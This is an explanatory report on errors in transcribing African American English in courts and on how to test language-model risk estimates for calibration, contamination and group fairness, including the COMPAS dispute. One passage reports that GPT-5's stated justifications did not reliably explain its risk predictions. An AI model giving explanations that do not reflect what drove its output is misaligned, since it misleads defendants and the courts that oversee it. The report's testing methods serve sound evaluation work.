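The Black court reporters did not transcribe significantly more accurately than the others, although they paraphrased more sentences correctly (44% against 29%). Jones and Kalbfeld write in a blog post, also titled *Testifying While Black*, that the Black court reporters often made a point of saying they didn't talk like the speakers they were transcribing.

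### Why word accuracy is a poor test

The usual measure of transcription quality is the **word error rate**:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words the speaker said. The measure counts every word equally, so a harmless error can score worse than one that reverses the meaning. Both errors below come from the Philadelphia study.

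| Speech | Transcript | Word error rate | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| He don't be in this neighborhood | He will be in this neighborhood | 1/6 = 17% | Reversed |
| What had happened was | What happened was | 1/4 = 25% | None |

A vendor's claim of 95% word accuracy doesn't show how many statements contain errors that matter. If sentences average ten words and errors fall at random, only about 60% of sentences (0.95¹⁰) would be free of errors. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is usually higher, but an assessor should still ask for sentence-level results.

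### What happened to Rachel Jeantel's testimony

In 2013 a Florida jury acquitted George Zimmerman of murdering Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. The main prosecution witness was Rachel Jeantel, a 19-year-old friend of Martin's who had been on the phone with him until moments before his death. She testified for nearly six hours and contradicted Zimmerman's account of whether Martin was running away from him.

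One juror later called her hard to understand and not credible. Another said that nobody mentioned her in more than 16 hours of deliberation. The jurors had little or no access to the transcript, so they couldn't read the parts they had missed.

Rickford and King (2016), in *Language and Linguistics on Trial*, analysed nearly 15 hours of recordings and found that her speech, which many people online called incoherent, followed the grammar of AAE closely. She left off the "-s" in verbs such as "makes" in 119 of 120 cases, and the possessive "-s" in 107 of 113, but the plural "-s" only 27% of the time. Other AAE speakers also drop the plural much less often than the other two, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

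The case can't establish that Jeantel's dialect changed the verdict. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) lists other possible reasons for the acquittal, including the choice of a murder charge over manslaughter and the makeup of the jury. The case does show that jurors can hear hours of important testimony and then ignore it. Jeantel also had to defend herself in court over a deposition transcript that, according to Jones and Kalbfeld, contained something she had never said. A model asked to find contradictions between her deposition and her testimony would have reported this transcription error as one.

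Rickford and King found similar errors in a police transcript of a call from a California jail in 2015. The suspect said "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning he was about to be admitted, but the transcript had "I'm fit to be admitted". In another line, he was reporting someone else's words about taking a TV. The transcriber couldn't make out the start of the sentence and kept only "I'm gonna take the TV", which reads like the suspect's own plan.

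### How listeners judge the speaker

Even a perfect transcript can hurt a defendant if the reader thinks less of people who talk like the defendant. To test for this bias, King, Vaughn and Dunbar (2022), in *Dialect on Trial*, had a 32-year-old Black professor record a two-minute account of his weekend, made to resemble an alibi, once in African American English (AAE) and once in Standard American English (SAE). They randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to hear one version and told them nothing about the speaker.

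Students who heard the AAE version were more likely to think that the speaker was Black, less educated and involved in a gang. Listeners to the two versions did not differ in how credible or trustworthy they found him. Most listeners overall thought that he was working class or lower and had no college degree, so switching to SAE did not remove every stereotype. King's 2024 slides also describe a perception experiment, run with the same colleagues, in which listeners to the AAE version judged the speaker's character more harshly and thought he was more prone to crime.

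The evidence that African American English (AAE) affects impressions of a speaker is stronger than the evidence that it changes verdicts. King and Rickford cite mock-jury experiments by Kurinec and Weaver as evidence that AAE leads to more guilty verdicts, but the results were mixed. Jurors thought the AAE-speaking witness was less professional and less educated. Yet when the evidence favoured the prosecution, they were more likely to convict a defendant who spoke General American English.

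### Speech recognition and AI-drafted reports

Speech recognition software has also had trouble with AAE. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) documented racial disparities in the commercial systems of the time. The technology has changed a lot since then, so an assessor should treat that result as a reason to test the current system, not as an estimate of its errors. Given the results from Philadelphia, a court should not assume that human transcribers would do better. A fair test would compare the software with the court's own transcribers on the same recordings.

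Modern systems can also introduce errors that older ones did not, when a language model corrects the raw transcript. According to Calder and colleagues, the model may change the spelling, grammar and speaker labels. A model told to fix grammar could easily treat "he be working" as a mistake. If it assigns a sentence to the wrong speaker, an officer's suggestion can become the suspect's admission. Because the result reads smoothly, the reader can't tell from the text that the audio was unclear.

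The next step may be a witness statement or police report. Calder and colleagues expect police to hand models tasks including summarising body-worn video, by captioning frames and then rating how important each one is. Such a tool could get a caption wrong, or skip the seconds in which the suspect complied with an order. Calder and colleagues warn that added content can make a weak case look strong enough to charge.

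Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial of ADA, the tool that invented a description of a woman's height and hair, shows how hard such errors are to count. The evaluation relied on interviews with users and other stakeholders, and compared statements written by people with statements written by the tool. But the two sets of statements came from different witness interviews, so the comparison could not show which set more faithfully recorded what witnesses had said. A better test would have people and the tool write statements from the same recordings, then check every sentence against the audio.

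### Do language models turn AAE into SAE?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The researchers had a Gemini model translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE. They then gave each model the first part of a tweet and measured whether it preferred the AAE or the SAE ending. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

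On a set of 2,000 pairs, the models chose the African American English (AAE) ending 30% to 44% of the time after an AAE opening, and the Standard American English (SAE) ending 76% to 89% of the time after an SAE opening. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were associated with the strongest preference for SAE.

The paper's title claims more than its experiment tested. The models only chose endings and didn't have to edit, transcribe or summarise anyone's statement. The SAE endings were also machine-written, while the AAE endings came from real tweets, so the models may partly have preferred tidier text. Gemma 3's results were inconsistent, too, as it chose the AAE ending 63% of the time in the main test but 43% on the 2,000 pairs. The study is a good reason for a court to check its own tool for silent correction, but it doesn't measure how often that happens there.

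The researchers partly fixed the problem by recording how each model's internal activity differed between AAE and SAE versions of the same text, then adding that difference back in while the model ran. This raised the share of matching AAE endings by 18 to 24 percentage points, with little effect on SAE, and worked better than instructions in the prompt. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a court that rents a commercial system usually doesn't have.

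### What correction removes and what it hides

Suppose a woman tells an officer "he be threatening me", meaning that he threatens her regularly. If the software writes "he is threatening me", the transcript describes a single threat instead of a pattern, which could lower the score on a domestic abuse form. Or suppose a man tells his probation officer "I BEEN quit drinking", meaning that he quit long ago and hasn't gone back. Some of the Philadelphia court reporters turned stressed "been" into "have been". The same error here would produce "I have been quitting drinking", which sounds as if he is still struggling.

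The speaker also can no longer recognise and defend their own words. If a lawyer reads the corrected version back at trial, an honest witness may deny having said it and appear to be lying.

But one argument for correction is that an accurate SAE version would expose the defendant to less prejudice from both human readers and models. The students in the alibi experiment linked AAE with gangs, and a later section describes language models that judge AAE speakers more harshly than SAE speakers. Dialect can also change how a model interprets the content. In the 2026 study, models classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral gave different answers to the AAE and SAE versions in 13% to 48% of cases, even after the researchers screened out unstable translations.

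Courts should keep the verbatim transcript as the record, with a clearly labelled SAE version beside it. Someone fluent in AAE should write that version, and the speaker or their lawyer should have a chance to correct it. Giving a risk tool only the SAE version may reduce prejudice, but a court that does this should be able to show that the rewrite preserved the speaker's meaning.

### How to check a transcription system

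The assessor should start with a random sample of the kinds of recordings the tool will be used on, such as those from interview rooms, jail phones and body cameras. Clean studio audio will make the system look better than it is. The sample should include many speakers, because 200 sentences from five people are little evidence of how well the system transcribes anyone else.

Two people who know the local dialect should then transcribe each recording independently, without seeing the software's version, and settle any disagreements with the help of a third. The assessor should choose these transcribers by testing their accuracy, not by their race or by how well they say they understand AAE. In Philadelphia, 21 of the 27 court reporters believed they understood AAE somewhat or very well.

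Next, the reviewers compare the transcripts and mark each error that changes the meaning. Spelling and punctuation differences count only if they do so. The reviewers can start with the categories from the Philadelphia study, which are who, what, when, where, and whether the sentence is a statement, question or denial. For transcripts made by software, they should add invented passages, missing passages and words given to the wrong speaker.

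The last step is to compare the groups. In a hypothetical check of 200 statements from AAE speakers and 200 from SAE speakers, suppose that 24 and 10 contain an error that changes the meaning. The rates are 12% and 5%, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the statements are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.028

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. The software is probably worse for AAE speakers, but the sample is too small to establish by how much. Grouping people by how they speak is better than grouping them by recorded race, since many Black defendants speak SAE and would hide the problem in the average.

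If the tool also edits or summarises, the reviewers should repeat the comparison after each step. Otherwise they can't tell whether the speech recognition transcribed a sentence incorrectly or the language model rewrote it.

Finding qualified reviewers may take effort. US federal rules require interpreters only for people who mainly speak "a language other than English", which leaves out AAE. Yet in 2010 the Drug Enforcement Administration advertised for nine translators of "Ebonics", another name for AAE, to help with wiretaps. The Philadelphia researchers oppose using translators in court and want court reporters tested on AAE before certification, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). A court can still hire AAE speakers to check transcripts without changing the dialect's status.

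A transcript can be checked only if the recording still exists. In a British police interview, a Jamaican Creole speaker said that he heard shots, fell to the ground and started to run. The transcript recorded this as "I drop the gun, and then I run". An interpreter caught the mistake by checking the transcript against the audio. The defence should get the recording, the raw transcript and every edited version early enough for its own expert to listen before the hearing.

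## Getting a risk estimate from a language model and testing its accuracy

A language model will produce a risk estimate for almost any case file, and the number looks equally convincing whether or not it is related to reoffending. The only way to test the estimates is to compare them with what real defendants later did. An assessor also needs to know how the developer obtained the estimates, because the same model can give different answers about the same person depending on the prompt.

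### Four ways to ask

The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person will be arrested again within four years. The answers are easy to score, but they leave out most of what a judge needs. A defendant with a 5% risk and one with a 45% risk should both get a "no", because neither is likely to be arrested again. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whether each of 1,003 people facing drug charges in Washington, DC, would reoffend. The model answered no for all of them.

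The researchers then showed the model two defendants at a time and asked which was more likely to be arrested again. A defendant's risk score is the share of comparisons in which the model picked that defendant. These scores rank defendants but don't give their probability of rearrest. They also depend on who else is in the group, which would be hard to defend in court because the same defendant could look risky in one group but safe in another.

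Most people would get a risk estimate from a chatbot by asking for a percentage, which works with any model. The court can compare the percentages with actual arrest rates and choose its own cutoff. But the model writes the percentage as text, and it may favour certain numbers. In *Depth or Description?* (2026), which included questions about animals, 77% to 97% of the models' stated answers were exactly 0% or 100%.

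A more technical method uses the probabilities that the model computes before it writes each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the prompt offers two answers, A for a new arrest and B for none, the risk score is

risk = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 42%, B 28%, and all other tokens 30%. The score is 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list of answers, so the assessor should swap A and B, ask again and average the two scores.

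This method gives finely graded scores, but the probabilities are not available for some commercial models. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer token may just repeat a conclusion already in the text. The probability that a model will write "A" also need not equal the probability that the defendant will be arrested.

A model can also fill in a structured clinical guide, a list of risk factors that a clinician rates one at a time before reaching an overall judgement. The HCR-20V3, for example, covers 20 factors for violence, including past violence, insight and future living situation. A lawyer can check each rating against the file and dispute individual ratings. However, ratings of factors like insight are a matter of opinion, and limiting the model to a fixed list removes part of the benefit of having it read the whole file.

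### Why the wording and the runs must vary

Chat systems usually pick each token partly at random, so one prompt might produce 40% on the first run and 55% on the next. Developers can often reduce this randomness, as Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026) did in *AgenticSimLaw* for their single-prompt tests of rearrest prediction. Reducing it makes the answers more repeatable but no more accurate, and they can still change with the wording of the prompt. The order of the facts can also matter. Lowe and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mini slightly favoured whichever case came first, so they ran every comparison in both orders.

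Suppose an assessor writes ten reasonable versions of the question and runs each 20 times on the same file, and the average risk estimates for the versions range from 38% to 61%. If the court's cutoff is 50%, whether the defendant counts as high risk depends on the wording. The assessor should repeat this test for many defendants and report how many change category with the wording. Cost should not prevent this, since Lowe and colleagues paid about $6 for nearly 100,000 comparisons.

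Some runs produce no usable answer. Chun and colleagues got a high rate of malformed responses, and when *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o on COMPAS data, the model sometimes declined to predict. The assessor should count these failures instead of dropping them. If a model refuses to answer in most sex offence cases, for example, an accuracy figure that omits the refusals will mostly reflect its performance on other offences.

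Trying many prompts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a vendor tests 50 prompts on the same 200 cases and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. The vendor should choose the prompt using one set of cases, fix the model version and settings, and then test on cases that were not used to choose the prompt. The vendor should also repeat the test for each new version of the model.

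### Testing calibration

To test calibration, the assessor groups defendants by the risk the model gave them and counts how many in each group were arrested again. In this hypothetical example, the model gave only three different percentages.

| Stated risk | Defendants | New arrests if the model is right | Actual new arrests | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 45 | 15% |
| 40% | 250 | 100 | 75 | 30% |
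| 60% | 200 | 120 | 90 | 45% |

Of the 200 defendants to whom the model gave a 60% risk of a new arrest, 90 (45%) had one, so the model overstated their risk by 15 percentage points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.035, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 52%, and this excludes 60%. With only 20 defendants and nine arrests, the interval would have been roughly 23% to 67%. That includes 60%, so the test could not have shown that the estimate was wrong.

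Researchers often condense such a table into the **expected calibration error** (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of people in each row. Here it is

(300 × 0.05 + 250 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15) / 750 ≈ 0.093

or about 9 percentage points. A low ECE is not enough by itself. A model that gives everyone the average rate has no calibration error but can't tell any two defendants apart, so the assessor needs the AUC as well. The ECE can also hide extreme answers. In *Depth or Description?*, it was about 0.09 for both stated percentages and token probabilities, even though most of the stated percentages were exactly 0 or 100.

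Miscalibration is often fixable. In the table, the actual rate is always three-quarters of the stated one, so multiplying every estimate by 0.75 would correct the numbers and leave the ranking unchanged. Real errors are rarely this uniform, but a statistician can fit a correction on one set of local cases and check it on another. That correction may not work elsewhere. *MedJev* (2026), which tested a medical model on ten benchmarks, found that corrections fitted on one benchmark did not reliably help on others.

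When an outcome is rare, most of the people a model flags may not go on to have it, even if the model is well calibrated. According to *The Contextual Imperative*, where 5% of people have the outcome, fewer than 30% of those flagged by even a high-performing model will have it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent offence, and a model flags 40 of them along with 95 of the other 950. The model has flagged 80% of those who would commit a violent offence and only 10% of the rest, but 95 of the 135 people it flagged would not have committed one.

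### What researchers found on census and medical data

Much of the research on language models as risk scores builds on *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). Cruz and colleagues released folktexts, a software package that turns rows of US census data into short descriptions of people and asks a model about them. In the main task, the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, such as age and occupation. They tested 17 language models on 160,000 people and, for comparison, trained two statistical models on 1.5 million others.

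| Model | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, stated number | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat version | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | – | 0.03 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | – | 0.00 | – |

The language models ranked people well without any training on the task. Most beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, though none matched XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Their multiple-choice probabilities were badly calibrated. Asking GPT-4o for a number instead of a multiple-choice answer cut its average error from 18 points to 8 but made its ranking slightly worse.

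Part of the problem came from the extra training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Raw models gave scores that bunched around 50%, while the chat versions often gave scores near 0 or 100%, even when the facts left the answer uncertain.

Those models are now old, and the study wasn't about crime. A person's income is already settled when they answer a survey, whereas a rearrest depends on events after the prediction. Courts can still learn from the study's prompts, which described the population each person came from because no score can be calibrated for every population at once. A court's prompt should likewise describe the defendants it covers and the period in which the outcome is counted.

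In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used the same software to test four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, none of them about crime. Performance varied widely. GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.92 for predicting which critically ill patients would die in hospital, but only 0.49, no better than guessing, for predicting which diabetic patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

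A model's performance on one task was also a weak guide to its performance on another from the same dataset. The choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC. A model that predicts missed hearings well could therefore be poor at predicting violent arrests in the same court.

In many tasks, the scores were too high for nearly everyone or too low for nearly everyone. They seemed to reflect which facts mattered but not how common the outcome was. In a more extreme case from 2026, reported in *MedJev*, the medical model's average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but 2.6% of patients died. The same model was well calibrated on medical exam questions, so a vendor's calibration results on exam questions are no substitute for results on defendants.

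Ren and colleagues also found that a model usually predicted badly when it gave nearly everyone a similar score. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where its scores were widely spread, compared with 0.72 overall. A court could check the spread of scores to reject a poor tool before collecting any outcomes, but Ren and colleagues warn against using this check as a replacement for testing on cases with known results.

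### Can a language model beat an actuarial baseline?

The strongest result in favour of language models comes from Laqueur and Copus's *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026). They had seven models read the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and assess the risk of rearrest. The baseline was a machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. This model is probably closely related to their earlier New York parole model. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the baseline without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task.

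This is impressive, because developers normally need thousands of past cases to build an actuarial tool. The article is still forthcoming, however, and its abstract gives neither the AUCs nor their margins of error. With 113 transcripts, those margins are bound to be wide. For an AUC of A, with m people who had a new arrest and n who did not, a standard approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / mn

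If 34 of the 113 had a new arrest and the AUC was 0.70, the standard error would be about 0.056 and the 95% confidence interval would be 0.59 to 0.81. That interval covers most of the range from a weak instrument to a very good one. With 1,000 transcripts and the same arrest rate, it would narrow to 0.66 to 0.74.

The uncertainty about GPT-5's lead may be smaller than this suggests, because both models assessed the same people and some cases are hard for any method. If the errors in the two AUCs had a correlation of 0.5, a lead of less than about 0.11 could still be due to chance. Testing seven models also made it more likely that at least one would beat the baseline by chance. A court should want to see the result repeated on a new, larger set of transcripts with the model it plans to use, whether that is GPT-5 or another.

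The comparison also changed both the model and the data, because GPT-5 read the hearing transcripts and the baseline used administrative data. GPT-5's lead could come from its general knowledge or from information that only the transcripts contain, such as a prisoner's plans for housing. Giving GPT-5 only the 91 variables, and training a conventional model on the transcripts, would help separate the two explanations. If most of the gain comes from the transcripts, a simpler model that the defence can inspect might capture it too. Selective labels are also a concern, because researchers can observe rearrest only for people who left prison.

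Lowe and colleagues' results for the Washington defendants were much worse. GPT-4o mini's scores had essentially no correlation with rearrest over four years (−0.023). Adding them to a statistical model that already used age, charges and criminal record did not significantly improve its predictions (p = 0.79).

The researchers compared each defendant only with others whom a statistical model had rated as similarly risky. This made the test hard, because the language model got little credit for predicting what the statistical model already predicted. The near-zero correlation means that the court would have gained nothing by adding the language model's estimates to the statistical model's, but the language model might still rank a full mix of defendants better than chance.

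The two studies are compatible because GPT-5 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o mini and was given hearing transcripts, while GPT-4o mini was given the same short list of facts as the statistical model it was compared with. Another part of Lowe and colleagues' study suggests that the text matters. When GPT-4o mini was given the abstracts of scientific papers, its scores helped predict citations, and for one journal they improved the precision of the analysis as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. A court with only a table of prior convictions therefore has little reason to expect a language model to improve on an ordinary risk assessment instrument.

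Any method can predict poorly from a short list of facts. Chun and colleagues used survey data on 1,412 young Americans, 28% of whom had a new arrest within three years. The highest AUC among their statistical models was 0.66. The most accurate of these models was right 76% of the time, compared with about 72% for predicting that no one would be arrested.

Researchers also tried small language models with several kinds of prompt, including a simulated trial in which one copy of a model argued that the person would be rearrested, another argued the opposite, and a third acted as judge. These debates produced more stable results than single prompts. But the models were not reliably more accurate when they reported higher confidence, so judges shouldn't trust an estimate more because it is labeled "90% confident".

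### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Some studies compare the output of language models with human decisions instead of with later arrests. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), experts and language models applied the HCR-20V3 to invented cases. The models gave higher risk scores, agreed with one another more than the experts did, and often recommended more intensive supervision. They emphasised history and other fixed facts, while the experts gave more weight to recent improvement and the potential for rehabilitation.

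Because the cases were invented, nobody can know whose ratings were closer to the truth. Consistency is worth having, since a defendant's score should not depend on who does the rating. But models can agree perfectly and all be 20 points too high. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so shared errors are quite likely. The emphasis on history is also a concern for parole, where someone who has changed a great deal in prison still has the same record.

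*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 sexual, drug-related and violent cases. Such a comparison can show whether a model would change current practice, but not whether it would predict reoffending better. If a board grants parole to 20% of applicants, a model that always recommends denial will agree with the board in 80% of cases.

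Even a model that really does agree with human decisions may be repeating their mistakes. Laqueur and Copus estimated in earlier work that New York's parole board could have released the same number of people with roughly half the arrest rate. A model that copied the board's decisions exactly would have produced the same arrest rate. Where a model disagrees with the board, the model may be right about the risk. A vendor who advertises "94% agreement with judges" has therefore given no evidence of accuracy.

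### Test cases that were in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. The COMPAS records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 include people's later arrests. Many websites and research papers have reproduced these records, so a language model may have been trained on them. Its score on them could then overstate how well it would predict whether a new defendant will be arrested again.

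Contamination is hard for outsiders to rule out because companies rarely disclose their full training data. Ren and colleagues argue that their models had not memorised whole rows of the public datasets, since performance varied so much between columns of the same table, but they could not rule out subtler effects of earlier exposure. Reformatting a record disrupts some verbatim recall, but it won't help if the model learned about a defendant's later crime from a newspaper.

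Lowe and colleagues tested indirectly whether GPT-4o mini remembered the scientific papers in their study. For papers that *Science* had published, they asked it which of four journals to submit to. It picked *Science* only 12% of the time, which suggests that it did not recognise them. An assessor could run a similar test by giving the model half of a court record and asking it to complete it. If the model supplies the correct details, the record is useless for testing its accuracy. If it fails, the record is probably safer to use, but the model may still have learned something from it.

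The best protection is to test the model on outcomes it could not have seen, either because the court never published them or because they happened after the training data end. A few months of new cases may be enough for missed hearings, but rearrest within three years would take too long for most courts to observe, so they would need unpublished records from earlier years. The assessor should also switch off web search and remove anything in the file written after the decision date, since a later notice revoking someone's parole, for example, would reveal the outcome.

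### Do the stated reasons drive the estimate?

Language models can give reasons for their estimates, whereas an actuarial instrument can only list the points it assigned in an individual case. But Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's stated justifications did not reliably explain its predictions, so a defence lawyer who rebuts a stated reason may not change the estimate. Chun and colleagues describe their simulated trials as plausible accounts of a model's reasoning that do not show whether its conclusion is correct.

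An assessor can check whether a fact the model cites affected its risk estimate by changing that fact and asking again. For example, if a model gives a defendant a 55% risk and cites a missed hearing and the lack of a steady job, the assessor makes several versions of the file, each with one change, and runs each version 20 times.

| Version of the file | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
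| Missed hearing removed | 54% |
| Steady job added | 43% |
| Address moved to a wealthier area | 47% |

If the estimates for each version have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 6 × √(2/20), or about 1.9 points. Removing the missed hearing therefore made no detectable difference, even though it appeared in the model's explanation. The job and the address did affect the estimates. The address was missing from the explanation, and a court would want to know that before relying on the explanation.

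Each edited file must be internally consistent. If the assessor deletes a missed hearing but leaves in the warrant that followed it, the model can still infer the missed hearing. A missed hearing and a breach of curfew might each be enough to produce a high estimate. Removing only one would then change nothing, so the assessor should also try removing both. Results from one defendant's file may not hold for others, so the test needs a sample of files, and some of the edits should be to facts that ought to be irrelevant.

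A model's stated reason can match how it scores defendants and still be a bad reason. When Lowe and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for one-sentence explanations, it mostly cited past arrests and convictions. Its scores did follow criminal history, and their correlation with having a prior felony conviction was 0.91. But among these defendants, criminal history did not predict who would be arrested again.

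## Comparing error rates between groups of defendants

A risk assessment instrument can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of errors. It might label too many people who would not reoffend as high risk in one group, and miss too many future reoffenders in the other. In the best-known dispute about this, over COMPAS, both sides' figures were correct.

### The COMPAS dispute

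ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County, Florida, then searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
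| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

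Northpointe, the developer, replied that a fair label should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. The bottom row of the table shows that the labels roughly met this standard, since about six in ten people labelled higher risk had a new arrest, whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on the same data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races but had unequal error rates at every cutoff.

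According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing mistake in ProPublica's data inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive rates but does change the bottom row. The relative gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates is wider for predictions of violence, for which *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives rates of 14.2% and 4.9%, respectively.

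### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a court scores two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A will reoffend, but only 30% of group B. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of future reoffenders, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and will reoffend | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

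In both groups, 70% of flagged defendants reoffend, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders. Yet a defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags and, because 30% of flags are wrong in each group, more mistaken ones too. Those mistaken flags also fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders, which raises the chance that any one of them is flagged.

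Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If the tool has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it never flags anyone by mistake.

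A developer could equalise the error rates instead. If the tool still caught 70% of group A's reoffenders but its false positive rate there was 12.9%, the same as group B's, it would flag 350 reoffenders and about 64 other people in group A. Flagged defendants would then have an 84% risk of reoffending in group A and a 70% risk in group B, so a judge who read a flag the same way for everyone would be wrong about one of the groups.

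The size of the gap in error rates between groups can depend on which model the developer chooses. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a search among models that performed almost equally well in training. The search cut the largest error-rate gap between any two subgroups to 5% on the test data. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer looked for a model with smaller gaps.

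### Arguments for each measure

Northpointe's standard, an equal PPV across groups, is called **predictive parity**. The main argument for it is that without it, a judge would have to adjust the score for the defendant's group. COMPAS fails this standard when women are compared with men. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so a judge who interprets the label the same way for both sexes will overestimate the women's risk.

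A tool can be calibrated and still be crude in a way that hurts one group. Suppose half the defendants in a poor neighbourhood have a 20% risk and the other half have a 60% risk. A tool that uses only the neighbourhood rates them all at 40%, which is perfectly calibrated but very unfair to the first half.

ProPublica's standard, equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, is called **error rate balance**. The argument for it is that race should not affect a person's chance of being wrongly flagged if they would not have reoffended. Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates leads to unequal punishment. If the gap is 0.171 and everyone flagged spends 60 more days in jail, non-reoffenders in group A spend on average 0.171 × 60, or about 10, more days in jail than those in group B. Where a flag brings help, such as a text reminder, the false negative rate matters more,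 because the people harmed are those who needed help and didn't get it.

One objection to this standard is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the police arrest another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, none of them reoffends, and the tool correctly labels them all low risk. The false positive rate falls from 30% (150 of 500) to 15% (150 of 1,000), but the same 150 people are still wrongly flagged as high risk.

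A third standard, **statistical parity**, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova considers it hard to justify when predicting reoffending. Others compare individuals instead of groups and require similar treatment for similar defendants, so they must define which defendants are similar. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) concludes from an experiment with human participants that the comparison should take account of age and sex but ignore race.

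Predictive parity and error rate balance both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this biases the debate. If police arrest Black people more readily, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A fairness constraint that appears to reduce accuracy may then be correcting for that bias, because the accuracy being measured is accuracy at predicting arrests rather than crimes. Given the earlier evidence on policing, the argument is stronger for drug possession than for violent crime.

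### COMPAS against lay people

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending more accurately than people with no training. They used 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's data and recruited workers online. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted which of them would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote counted as the human prediction. COMPAS was right around 65% of the time, which was no better than the untrained workers.

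The result embarrassed the industry, but the comparison favored the lay participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right, so they could improve with practice. Judges rarely get such feedback, and in studies without it, people were considerably less accurate. The participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find those facts in a file full of irrelevant material.

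### Three language models on the same defendants

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari and colleagues tested three language models that are now old on the same 1,000 defendants: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo. The models read the same descriptions as the lay people, covering age, sex, charge and criminal record, and answered the same yes-or-no question. The researchers ran every test with and without the defendant's race.

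Records show that 47.6% of the defendants reoffended. All three models predicted a higher rate, while COMPAS and the lay people came close to the recorded one. The models overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. Black defendants still received the most "yes" answers, almost 50% more than either of the other groups, because their recorded rate of reoffending was higher. The paper reports no results for Asian or Native American defendants because the sample included only eight.

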